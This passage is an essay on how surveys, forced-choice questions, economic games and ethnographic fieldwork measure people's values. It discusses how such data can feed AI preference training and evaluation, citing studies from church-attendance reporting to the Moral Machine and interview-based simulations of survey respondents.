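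Lamont and Swidler seem to be right about the study of values, and one of Jerolmack and Khan's own examples helps to show it. Americans report going to church about twice as often as they actually go, while Europeans do not exaggerate in this way. The American answers are a bad measure of attendance, but the exaggeration suggests that many Americans think they ought to go, or want others to think they do, which counting churchgoers would not reveal. A value is partly a standard by which people judge their own conduct, so people who exaggerate may hold the value but fail to live up to it, or they may only want to look good. To tell which, a researcher needs to know whether they feel guilty, make excuses or try to change, and neither an attendance count nor a single survey answer would show that.

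### A sketch artist and a police line-up

Vaisey had made the best-known case for forced choices five years earlier, in *Motivation and justification* (2009). He used the National Study of Youth and Religion, which surveyed 3,290 American teenagers in 2002 and 2003. One question asked how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right or wrong in a particular situation. They had to pick one of four moral scripts:

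- do what would make them feel happy
- do what would help them get ahead
- follow the advice of a parent, teacher or other adult they respected
- do what God or scripture says is right.

The study also included long interviews, and Vaisey analysed a sample of 50. Few of these teenagers could state clear principles for telling right from wrong, and some contradicted themselves. Yet the script that teenagers picked from the list strongly predicted the morally relevant behaviour they reported about two and a half years later. A researcher who had only the interviews might reasonably have concluded that the teenagers had almost no moral outlook.

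Vaisey explains this by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. He argues that quick, largely unconscious dispositions drive most behaviour, and that people use slower, conscious reasoning mainly to justify themselves when someone asks. Interviews draw on this slower reasoning. He compares being interviewed to describing a criminal to a sketch artist, which is difficult even for a witness who saw the face clearly. Answering a forced-choice question is more like picking the criminal out of a line-up, where the witness only has to recognise the face.

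The line-up comparison also suggests how forced choices can fail. If the right person isn't in the line-up, some witnesses will choose whoever looks most like him. Similarly, a teenager who decides by asking what would hurt other people least would not have found her script on Vaisey's list, and might have picked the advice of an adult as the closest option. Whoever drew up the list would need to have learned from interviews, fieldwork or earlier research which scripts people use.

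Even so, the result is important evidence that such answers are not meaningless. If the teenagers had chosen at random, as someone with a non-attitude might, their choices could not have predicted anything years later. The question measured something stable that the interviews had largely missed.

Jerolmack and Khan object that Vaisey never observed any behaviour. The teenagers reported their own conduct in a later round of the same survey, so both measures were questionnaire answers. Jerolmack and Khan suggest that the match proves, at most, that the two surveys were similar situations.

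Suppose, for example, that 30% of teenagers cheat at school, whichever script they pick. All the cheaters who chose happiness admit it, but a third of those who chose God do not. The survey would then show cheating rates of 30% for the happiness group and 20% for the God group, and the script would seem to predict cheating when it predicted only who admits to it. The church attendance figures make this a real possibility. But it would require teenagers who picked different scripts to differ in how truthfully they report, and nobody has shown that this accounts for all of Vaisey's results.

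Vaisey's explanation is also open to doubt. Miles, Brett and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Models of Cognition and Action*, point out that psychologists still disagree about whether there are two kinds of thinking, and that nobody knows which kind a forced-choice survey measures. They cite one experiment in which moral decisions relied on deliberate rather than automatic thought. But a survey question can predict conduct even if the theory behind it is wrong.

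### Swiss voters and imaginary immigrants

Unlike Vaisey, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto had a record of real decisions. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities put foreigners' applications for citizenship to a local vote. Before each vote, residents received a leaflet that gave details such as each applicant's country of origin, age, education and command of the language. They then accepted or rejected each applicant by secret ballot.

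In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (2015), the researchers asked a representative sample of Swiss citizens to judge imaginary applicants with the same kinds of attributes. In some formats, people read about one applicant at a time, and in others they saw two side by side. The researchers combined the attributes at random to isolate the effect of each. If people rejected imaginary Turkish applicants more often than otherwise similar Germans, for example, the difference measured the effect of Turkish origin. The researchers compared these effects with those in the real votes.

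Most formats did well. The best was a paired design, in which people compared two applicants whose attributes were listed in a table. On average, its estimates came within about two percentage points of the effects in the real votes. The survey took place about a decade after the votes had ended, and its respondents had not necessarily taken part in them. Comparing two profiles may work better than judging one because people have to read more carefully to tell them apart.

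This is the strongest evidence here in favour of forced choices, and the task resembles the one that AI annotators perform. But the researchers compared only the influence of each attribute across a whole population. They did not match any person's answers to that person's vote, so the study doesn't show that a survey can predict what an individual will do.

The Swiss survey succeeded at the task on which the Milwaukee survey failed, detecting the influence of a person's origin. The two studies differed in several ways that might explain this:

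| | Swiss citizenship | Milwaukee hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Real decision | Accept or reject an applicant | Call an applicant back |
| Survey question | Accept or reject an applicant | How likely are you to hire him? |
| Information in the survey | Much the same as in the leaflets | A short description heard over the telephone |
| Others to choose from | No fixed limit on acceptances in either | Rivals for the real job, none for Chad |
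| Who would know | Nobody in the real vote, and only researchers in the survey | Colleagues in the real case, and a caller in the survey |

Another advantage of the paired format was that people could reject a Turkish applicant without seeming prejudiced, even to themselves, because they could point to a difference in education or language. An employer who told a caller that he would not hire a black ex-offender could less easily explain his choice that way.

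In their earlier study of the real votes, Hainmueller and Hangartner found that country of origin mattered more than any other attribute, including language skills and integration. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from richer parts of northern and western Europe. The survey was accurate, so it reproduced such effects. Many of the same voters might say, if asked, that an applicant's nationality should not matter more than how well they had settled in. An AI system trained to match these choices would learn to discriminate as the voters had, whether or not the voters approved of it on reflection.

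### Eight hundred questionnaires and eighty interviews

Blackhall and colleagues surveyed 800 older people in Los Angeles about what to tell the dying, then interviewed 80 of them at length to find out what their answers meant. The researchers call these interviews ethnographic, but they did not live with the families or watch them make decisions, so the study does not compare what people said with what they did.

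The survey asked separately about two kinds of bad news, and the answers differed. The figures below give the share of each group who agreed.

| Group | Tell the patient that the cancer has spread | Tell the patient that it is terminal | Let the patient decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
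| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

In every group, some people who wanted doctors to name the disease did not want them to say that the patient would die of it. Even among European Americans, who are often assumed to favour openness, nearly a third did not think doctors should tell patients that they would die. Asking only whether doctors should "tell the truth" would have concealed the difference.

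The interviews helped explain why the groups disagreed. The team's 2001 article, *Bioethics in a Different Tongue*, reports that European American and African American respondents tended to describe the truth as giving patients control. Korean American and Mexican American respondents were more likely to describe it as cruel and even harmful to the patient. If hearing the news can do harm, a relative who hides it may be protecting the patient's health. A survey designer who saw the choice as between honesty and comfort would not have included that reason as an answer option.

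The interviews changed the interpretation of the survey most on the question of life support. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Towards Life Sustaining Technology* (1999) found that Mexican Americans and African Americans were both more likely than European Americans to want life support for themselves. A reader of the survey alone might have guessed that both groups highly valued prolonging life, perhaps for religious reasons.

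In the interviews, the two groups gave almost opposite reasons. Mexican Americans tended to believe that doctors would not suggest life support if a case were truly hopeless, so they saw an offer of it as a reason for hope. Many African Americans deeply distrusted the health system and feared that the care people got depended on what they could pay. In the survey, African Americans had generally accepted that doctors might withhold or withdraw life support, yet they were the group most likely to want it for themselves. These answers are compatible once one considers who would be making the decision.

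Patients with these reasons might respond differently if a doctor explained that treatment could no longer help. One who had wanted treatment out of trust might well change her mind, while one who had wanted it out of distrust might think the hospital was trying to save money. A hospital that knew only the survey answers would have no reason to handle the two conversations differently.

Mrs. Kim's interview showed that Korean Americans' answers also needed interpreting. A form that recorded only her wishes would have missed that her children's decision counted.

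But the interviews could not have replaced the survey. The team interviewed 80 people across four groups, or about 20 in each. If half of a group hold some view, a random sample of 20 will quite often contain as few as seven people who hold it, or as many as 13. The explanations are also what people told an interviewer, so Jerolmack and Khan's warning applies to them. Nobody followed the 800 to find out what they told their relatives, or what treatment they accepted when they were dying.

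### When a choice predicts conduct

A question predicts behaviour much better when it describes that behaviour closely. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed this in *Variables That Moderate the Attitude–Behavior Relation* (1979). They asked women about their attitudes at four levels of detail, then tracked whether the women used the contraceptive pill over the next two years.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
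|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

The same women seem either to ignore their attitudes on the subject or to follow them fairly closely, depending on the row. A woman can approve of birth control but not use the pill because she wants a child or prefers another method. LaPiere's study had a similar fault, because its questionnaire asked about a whole race and he compared the answers with how staff treated one couple.

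A detailed question is not enough if people answer it under conditions that differ from those of the real decision. The Milwaukee survey described Chad quite precisely, but employers answered by telephone and had no rival applicants to consider. In Kansas, the main difference was the audience. People who opposed drink in front of their neighbours voted against it but drank at home. The Swiss survey matched the real decision in wording, information and privacy, and its results were the most accurate.

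Glasman and Albarracín found in their review that attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were stable over time and came easily to mind. An annotator who contradicts herself when shown the same item again is therefore less likely to act on either answer. Direct experience helps too, so someone who has nursed a dying parent can probably predict her own conduct better than someone imagining it for the first time.

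By these standards, a click on Reply B should predict fairly well which reply people like the annotator would prefer in a chat window, where they would read the same words, probably alone and with little at stake. It is a much weaker guide to what she would do at her own father's bedside, with an uncle in the room and her father asking what the scan had shown. A company could narrow the gap by asking whether she would tell her own father this month if her uncle objected. Her answer would probably predict more than the click does, but it might still differ from what she would do. The Milwaukee employers also answered a question about hiring a particular man, and black applicants with a record heard back 5% of the time.

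## Experiments read alongside fieldwork

The Swiss citizenship survey did well partly because its respondents faced much the same question as the voters. Researchers who take a standard experiment to an unfamiliar society can't count on that, because the players may follow the rules and still think they are doing something the designers didn't intend. Someone who knows the society has a better chance of guessing what the players think they are doing.

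### The ultimatum game in 15 societies

In the ultimatum game, a researcher puts up a sum of money for two players who don't know each other's identity. One player, the proposer, offers a share to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. University students instead offer 40% to 45% on average and reject offers of 20% about half the time.

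*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports games with 564 pairs of players in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Experienced fieldworkers ran the games, with at least a day's wages at stake in each. The main text says average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the stake. The detailed results give a low of 25%, among the Quichua of Ecuador, and a high of 57%, among the whale hunters of Lamalera, Indonesia.

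| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Relevant feature of daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little cooperation outside the family |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | People share meat, but often reluctantly and for fear of gossip |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
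| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give up their own share of the meat |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | Not comparable, because responders saw invented offers | Crews divide each whale by fixed rules |

The strangest results came from the Au and Gnau. Many proposers offered more than half, and responders rejected these offers about as often as offers below half. A responder who refused an offer of 60% gave up more than four fifths of a day's wages. A researcher who had only the numbers might conclude that the players had misunderstood the game.

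Henrich and colleagues suggest another explanation. In Au and Gnau villages, as in much of Melanesia, people seek status by giving. Anyone who accepts a gift, even one they didn't ask for, must repay it, and the giver may ask for repayment at a bad time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support. People therefore often refuse very large gifts. If players brought these expectations to the game, they could have seen a generous offer as a bid for status and refused it to stay out of debt.

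At Lamalera, 63% of proposers offered exactly half, and most of the others offered more. When a crew there lands a whale, a designated person carefully divides it among the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others in the community. The researchers think dividing the stake may have felt like dividing a whale, because it was worth ten days' wages.

The explanation based on village fundraising applies to a different experiment, the public goods game, which the Orma of Kenya played. Each player could put any part of a sum of money into a common fund. The researcher doubled the fund and divided it equally among all four players. A selfish player would give nothing, but the Orma gave 58% on average, and a quarter of them gave everything. They immediately compared the game to *harambee*, a collection households contribute to when the community wants a road or a school, and named it "the harambee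 game".

### Predicted or supplied afterwards

When the team proposed the project, they predicted in broad terms that differences in societies' economic and social organisation would affect people's ideas of fairness. Before analysing the data, the fieldworkers ranked their societies on several such features, each time standing in a line and swapping places until nobody needed to move. Two measures together accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. One was how much people depended on cooperation with non-relatives. The other combined market trade, settlement size and political complexity.

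The rankings were subjective, and the fieldworkers probably knew how their own groups had played. As a partial check, an outside expert who had not seen the results also ranked the societies by complexity. His ranking correlated at 0.9 with Henrich's.

The team offered the explanations about gifts and whales only after seeing the results, and worded them cautiously. Nobody asked the Au, the Gnau or the people of Lamalera after the games what they had been thinking. The Aché seem to fit the pattern too, since they share meat and made generous offers. But the researcher there had explained the game by comparing it to how they share the fat of animals they hunt, so their offers can't show that they would have made the connection themselves.

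Explanations of this kind can also fit different results. The Hadza share meat too, and their sharing could have explained an offer of half. They offered a third, which the researchers explained by pointing to hunters who wait outside camp until dark so that they can sneak meat home. This detail comes from earlier ethnography, but the researchers chose it after seeing the result.

The games were anonymous and each pair played only once, so no proposer could have collected a debt. The gift explanation therefore requires the Au to have reacted out of habit. A researcher could test it by letting a lottery set the offers. If the Au still refused offers of 60% as often, fear of a debt to the proposer would be a poor explanation.

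The Orma case provides better evidence because the players themselves compared the public goods game to *harambee*, and because the comparison can be checked against what they gave. Richer households are expected to give more in a real *harambee*, and wealth was the only characteristic that significantly predicted contributions in the public goods game. Wealth did not predict offers in the ultimatum game, which the players had not connected with *harambee*. Only 24 people played the public goods game, and the researchers interpreted the pattern afterwards, but the results fit the comparison when they could easily have contradicted it.

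### When a better offer makes things worse

The Au refused money that seemed to come with obligations. Some people refuse money because of what they would have to give up for it. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied such refusals in surveys of 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

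All the participants opposed compromise on the issues studied, which included land, Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return. Some rejected any trade, however great the benefit to their people. The researchers call these participants moral absolutists and count the issue as a sacred value for them. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about four fifths of the refugees.

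Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. One set of deals for the settlers went as follows:

- In the basic deal, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, take in no refugees and live beside a Palestinian state.
- The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years.
- The third replaced the money with a symbolic concession. Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

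In some of the other experiments, the added benefit was a life free of violence instead of money.

When the deal included an added benefit, people who merely had a strong preference reacted with less anger and less support for violent opposition, while the moral absolutists reacted with more of both. The symbolic concession reduced the absolutists' anger and support for violence, although it changed little in practice because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel. Among the refugees, a symbolic concession by Israel roughly halved the odds that absolutists would report joy at news of a suicide attack.

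The participants in these experiments had a stake in the conflict, but the deals were hypothetical, and the researchers measured reported feelings and support for violence, not violent acts. In a later summary for the Library of Social Science (2018), Atran writes that material offers can backfire in this way, citing research with six populations, including Indonesians and Iranians.

The study also shows that a survey can detect a refusal to trade if its designers think to ask about one. In this case, they had to know which issues people held sacred and which concessions would matter. Ginges and colleagues quote an interview in which a Hamas spokesman said that talks on the right of return could begin once Israel apologised for 1948. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod describe interviewing leaders on both sides to compare their answers with those of the people they led.

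### The Yavapai and the dam

The surveys by Ginges and colleagues can show how many people refuse to trade, but little about what the refusal means to them. The sociologist Wendy Espeland examined one refusal at length. For more than 40 years, the US Bureau of Reclamation had planned a dam in Arizona that would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to about 400 people, most of them Yavapai. *Legally Mediated Identity* (Espeland 1994) draws on interviews, archives, fieldwork in the bureau and the reservation, and a year Espeland spent as a social analyst on the bureau's study of the dam.

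A 1969 law required the bureau to assess the dam's effects and compare it with alternatives. Its planners wanted a rational and democratic procedure, so they tried to put all the effects on common scales. The economic analysis gave everything a price. The social analysis rated and weighted each effect, then combined the results into a single number for each plan. It put moving the Yavapai on the same scale as moving a few other residents or reducing floods.

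Many Yavapai thought that this misrepresented what they stood to lose. They saw their relationship to that particular land as part of being Yavapai. As one teenager put it, "You don't sell your mother." Their history also mattered, because in 1875 the army had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles to another reservation, and many died on the way. The government later promised that they could stay at Fort McDowell for good. The bureau's method compared future consequences, so it could not account for the government breaking that promise.

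Officials and politicians often mistook the refusal to discuss a price for a bargaining tactic, understandably, because someone holding out for more money and someone who will never sell give the same answer to any single offer. Fieldworkers can tell them apart by observing what else they do. In 1981, nearly 100 Yavapai, about a quarter of the community, walked 32 miles through the desert to the state capitol to re-enact the 1875 march. The experiments by Ginges and colleagues suggest that raising the offer can also distinguish the two, since a bargainer should soften while someone who refuses to trade may become angrier.

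Espeland describes one community, and her interviews do not show how many of its members would have sold. But her account also suggests a defence of the formal procedure. Refusing to compare the land with flood control did not stop Phoenix's floods, and somebody had to choose a plan. For the first 30 years, the bureau did not treat the Yavapai as relevant in its documents, and the 1969 law forced it to consider them. Espeland thinks the dam would surely have gone ahead if the law had not also required alternatives. The Secretary of the Interior rejected the dam in 1981 and chose one of the alternatives.

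### Why a single scale cannot represent a refusal

Suppose a planner gives the Yavapai land a score of 100 and adds one point for every million dollars of compensation. On this scale, any payment above $100 million makes the dam a good deal for the Yavapai. If the planner raised the land's score to 10,000, a large enough payment would still outweigh it, but it would have to exceed $10 billion.

An infinite score would rule out every price, but the scale would then be useless whenever there was any risk. A plan with a 1% chance of flooding the reservation and one with a 50% chance would both score minus infinity, so the planner could not prefer the safer one.

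The planner could instead cap the value of money so that no payment adds more than 50 points. No sum would then buy the land outright. But on this scale, a very large payment would still justify a 40% chance of losing the land, because the expected loss of 40 points would be smaller than the gain of nearly 50. People who refuse to sell their land would probably refuse this gamble too.

Bradley–Terry scores have the same weakness, since any two of them differ by a finite amount. The annotator in the invented interview thought nobody should lie to a dying person who asks outright. Suppose a reward model in effect subtracts three points from a reply for recommending such a lie, but adds two for warmth and one and a half for clear advice. The reply then scores half a point higher than one with none of these features, even though the annotator did not mean that warmth and clear advice make the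 lie acceptable.

A scale can represent part of what Ginges and colleagues found by scoring the deal with the money lower than the deal without it. But the lower score would not show that people were objecting to the comparison itself. Espeland points out that putting a price on the Yavapai land contradicted the value that the price was supposed to express. She borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that some relationships depend on refusing such comparisons. For example, someone who would name a price for a friendship does not understand what a friend is.

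Developers could handle some refusals by ruling out certain answers and scoring only the rest. This would protect the annotator's rule about lying, but a fixed prohibition can be too rigid. The moral absolutists had rejected every trade, yet a symbolic concession reduced their opposition. Developers would also need to decide whose refusals to respect, because two groups may hold the same land sacred.

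### Forty million choices about car crashes

The Moral Machine website shows users a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone and asks them to click on the outcome they prefer, a choice many might prefer to refuse. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine experiment*. Joseph Henrich, who led the work on ultimatum games, was one of the researchers.

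The accidents varied in nine ways, including the age, sex, fitness and social status of the people at risk. As in the Swiss survey, the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the choices. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Users also showed weaker preferences for sparing women and people of high status. A German ethics commission had ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age, but Awad and colleagues warned policymakers to expect a backlash if they gave children no special protection.

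But users had no option to say that the car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered by randomly giving 2,352 people in the United States and Britain either two options or three, the third being to treat both groups equally. Among those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. So most of those who saved the women would presumably have preferred not to choose by sex. Their forced choices showed which group they favored, but not that they objected to a car acting on that preference.

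In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that Bigman and Gray had used the word "kill" in the first two options but not in the third, in which the car treats everyone equally. That car could also be described as killing indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

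The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who had set a slider for each of the nine features after making their choices. The middle of the slider meant equal treatment. Most results matched the original experiment. Users still favoured the young, and the most common setting for sex was the middle. Social status was the exception. Users had favoured high-status characters in their choices but chose equal treatment on the slider. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have kept some settings close to those choices.

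Equal treatment also needs a more exact meaning, since a car that ignores age must still go somewhere. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, offered 102 people specific rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was the most popular. For a choice between a child and an elderly person, support for the third option differed greatly across the three studies:

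| Third option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 61% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% |

The samples differed, and the last was small, so wording may not explain the whole decline. The results for sex were much more stable, with about 90% or more choosing the third option in each study. An official could be fairly confident that people in these samples did not want cars to choose by sex, but could not be as confident about age.

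### Watching people on the road

Working out who goes first is a constant part of driving, unlike choosing whom to kill, which drivers rarely have to do. In 2016, Erik Vinkhuyzen and Melissa Cefkin, who worked for the carmaker Nissan, described fieldwork on how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians deal with each other on ordinary streets. They argued that a self-driving car has to be socially acceptable to other road users as well as safe.

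Vinkhuyzen later joined Barry Brown and Mathias Broth to study the self-driving cars themselves. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. They were interested in yielding, which takes at least two people, one to offer the turn and another to notice and take it. The cars sometimes failed to yield, and sometimes failed to go when others yielded to them.

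People make these offers largely through movement. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, explains that road users combine movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. A driver who slows down early may be inviting a pedestrian to cross. If a self-driving car slows down because its software is uncertain, the pedestrian may see an invitation that nobody intended. A driver who gives way to a car that then doesn't move may be annoyed that the courtesy was ignored.

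In the videos, the cars' most common response to an unusual situation was to stop. The Conversation's *Driverless cars*, an earlier publication of Brown's article, points out that stopping is not always safe, for example in front of a fire engine. The footage dates from 2023 or before, and the cars have changed since then. But in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown still says that computers struggle with social interaction in traffic.

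People are more likely to post video of a strange incident than of an uneventful drive, so the clips can't show how often cars fail. The researchers also couldn't ask drivers what they meant when they waved or swerved.

The two bodies of work inform different decisions:

| Decision | The Moral Machine and its critics | Field and video studies |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to spare in an unavoidable crash | What people choose, and how the options change their choices | Almost nothing, since such crashes are rarely observed |
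| When to go and when to yield | Nothing | How people negotiate a turn, and how cars misread them |
| How to explain the car's behaviour to the public | Which rules people are likely to resent | Which movements other road users are likely to misunderstand |

Neither experiments nor fieldwork settles whether a car should follow public opinion when it conflicts with a principle such as the German rule on age. They also leave open how to divide smaller risks, which Awad and colleagues acknowledge are more common than unavoidable deaths. Suppose a car can save its passenger ten seconds by edging into a crossing, as local drivers do, at a slightly higher risk to pedestrians. Fieldwork could show that people there accept this from human drivers, and a survey could show how many would accept it from a machine. The company or a regulator would still have to decide how much added risk to pedestrians,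 if any, is acceptable to save ten seconds.

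## Trials that put interviews and field records into AI systems

A developer who wants a chatbot to learn from fieldwork has to turn the notes into training or test data. Each conversion makes the notes easier for a machine to use but discards part of them, and a different person often decides what to discard.

### From a kitchen to a rubric

In the invented interview, the annotator remembered her sick grandmother turning off the tap, beginning "This thing I have", and then asking about the rice. A team might turn that memory into a rubric item in four stages:

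| Stage | What the record might contain | What drops out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Her account of the evening in the kitchen | Her tone, and whatever nobody asked about | The interviewer and the annotator |
| Code | "Patient hints that she wants to know" | The tap, the rice and four months of silence | Whoever codes the transcript |
| Norm | Nobody should lie to a patient who asks outright | The fact that her grandmother only half asked | Whoever writes the norm |
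| Rubric item | One point if the reply does not advise lying to a patient who has asked | The family's reasons for keeping the secret | The developer |

The annotator stated this norm herself, but it doesn't cover the case she described, because her grandmother never asked outright. If the daughter wrote that her father keeps starting to ask and then changes the subject, the rubric item would not apply, even though the interview contained a very similar scene.

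The team could instead keep the scene. It could write a message from the daughter and a good reply, then train the model on the pair. This preserves more detail, but the model has to infer which details mattered. Or the team could use the scene as a test and ask people from similar families to judge what the model writes. These judges could supply context that the written scene left out, but their judgments alone would not correct the model.

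Most preference datasets keep only the outcome of a dispute, but some projects also record how people settled it. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) describes how community language work can produce such records, along with test utterances and error labels. Auditors can use all three to check Spanish voice interfaces.

*From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares qualitative coding with the practices in 101 papers on data annotation. Qualitative researchers usually create their own codes, revise them as they read, and stop when new material brings no new ideas, whereas annotators usually apply fixed labels to fixed pieces of text until the dataset is large enough. Wan and colleagues recommend letting annotators add labels and rewarding them for fuller interpretations. An annotator could then have added the label "half asked", though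 whoever wrote the norm might still have ignored it.

### AI systems as coders

Coding takes skilled people a long time, so developers may want a language model to do it. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 ethnographic descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. It scored each model with F1, which is 1 when a coder finds every real instance of a feature and reports no false ones.

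The models' average scores on the main set of 115 features ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The best models scored above 0.60 on features that ethnographers tend to describe explicitly, such as dancing or a funeral, but below 0.30 on features that require interpretation, such as psychological discomfort.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do much better. The human coding was also imperfect, since a single expert coded nearly all of the main set and two people who coded six other features agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57). But the models agreed with each other far less (0.23). The human coders tended to miss features that were present, while most models tended to report features that were absent. A model searching transcripts for deference to elders might therefore report it in a family where an uncle merely spoke first.

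People can keep control of the codes and let a model do some of the coding. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) used 12 interviews with mathematics teachers to develop a model's instructions and 60 more to compare its coding with codes that people had agreed on. Running the model several times helped identify coding decisions that changed between runs, which a person could then review. This saves labour, but it would miss a passage that the model misreads the same way every time.

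### People simulated from interviews

A model can also use a whole transcript without any coding. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money.

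The researchers gave a language model information about one participant at a time and asked it to answer as that person would. They have since revised the paper and rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. To make the test fair, they dropped 27 survey questions that also appeared in the interview, which left 150.

| What the model received | Survey answers it matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
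|---|---|---|
| Basic demographics and political views | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| *The same person, two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Always guessing the most common answer would match 59.3%, so demographics added almost nothing. The interview added a good deal, but the person's other survey answers added just as much. A conventional statistical model without interview data reached 72.6%, though it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions.

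The experiment measures how well a transcript predicts survey answers, so it doesn't measure anything an interview reveals beyond the survey's questions. If Mrs. Kim had taken part, the model would have scored a point for predicting that she wanted doctors to keep the machines running, but none for understanding *tori*, which explained both why she gave that answer and why she also wanted to die sooner.

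Park and colleagues also checked how often the transcripts contained the answers. On average, an interview stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. For social and moral attitudes, the share stated or implied was only 24%. Some of the implied answers were broad guesses. For example, one participant's remark about being very liberal in almost all situations was treated as implying an opinion on the death penalty. That is a reasonable guess about an American, but it depends on information about which opinions Americans tend to hold together. A model might lack this information about the Urapmin, and the researchers leave open whether the method works outside English.

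The interviews did not improve predictions in the games, where generosity cost the players money. The model's errors were about as large as if it had guessed the average choice for everyone. Jerolmack and Khan would probably have expected this, since an interview and a game are different situations. But an online game for a few dollars is also unlike most of daily life.

Even with both the interview and the survey answers, the simulations overstated how closely people's attitudes followed their political ideology. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants and 0.38 in the simulations, compared with 0.57 when the simulations used demographics alone. Pew Research Center does not use simulated respondents in its published polls, partly because studies have found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. Anyone studying conflicts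 within a community has the same reason for caution.

### Judging pictures of one's own culture

Interviews and discussions can also help to evaluate what an AI system produces. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Each wrote prompts for images of their own culture, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They commented on the results alone, then discussed them in a four-hour workshop. The researchers deliberately did not define a good representation. They sorted the participants' criticisms into five kinds:

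- Incorrectness: the model could not draw the Lotus Tower, a Sri Lankan landmark, correctly.
- Missingness: the images of Sri Lanka had no beaches, post offices or railway stations.
- Specificity: a sari looked northern Indian rather than Marathi.
- Coherence: people were boating at a *gurdwara*, a Sikh place of worship, where nobody does that.
- Connotation: every Pakistani man had a beard, which matched a Western stereotype.

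An ordinary rating form could cover the first kind, and Qadri and colleagues accept using one for it. The others need more local knowledge, which people could not always put into words. Some could say only that an image had a certain "vibe". That is too vague to turn into a useful rubric, but the same people could still judge the next image.

The participants also disagreed about what they wanted. In Pakistan, one woman thought pictures of a bazaar should show women in traditional clothes, even though she liked to wear crop tops herself. Another participant replied that one image in four could show a woman from a more modern part of society. That request concerns the mix of images, so separate scores for each image could not express it.

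No comparison group rated the same images on an ordinary form, so the study can't show how much a form with a comment box would have missed. The discussion may have changed some opinions as well as revealing them. The researchers leave it to future work to determine how to use such evaluations to improve a model.

### Repairs by the people using the system

The South Asian participants judged images that researchers had generated for them. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 academic researchers to keep diaries of times when a language model's answer did not fit their needs. These diaries are closer to a field record than ratings are, because they describe what people were trying to do, what went wrong and what they did next.

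One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American ones. Another, who was planning a mental health study, was worried when the model suggested that excluding people in the middle of a crisis would conflict with her chosen approach. Participants mostly responded by rewriting the prompt or adding examples. One started a new chat to clear earlier confusion, and another had no interest in learning prompting tricks.

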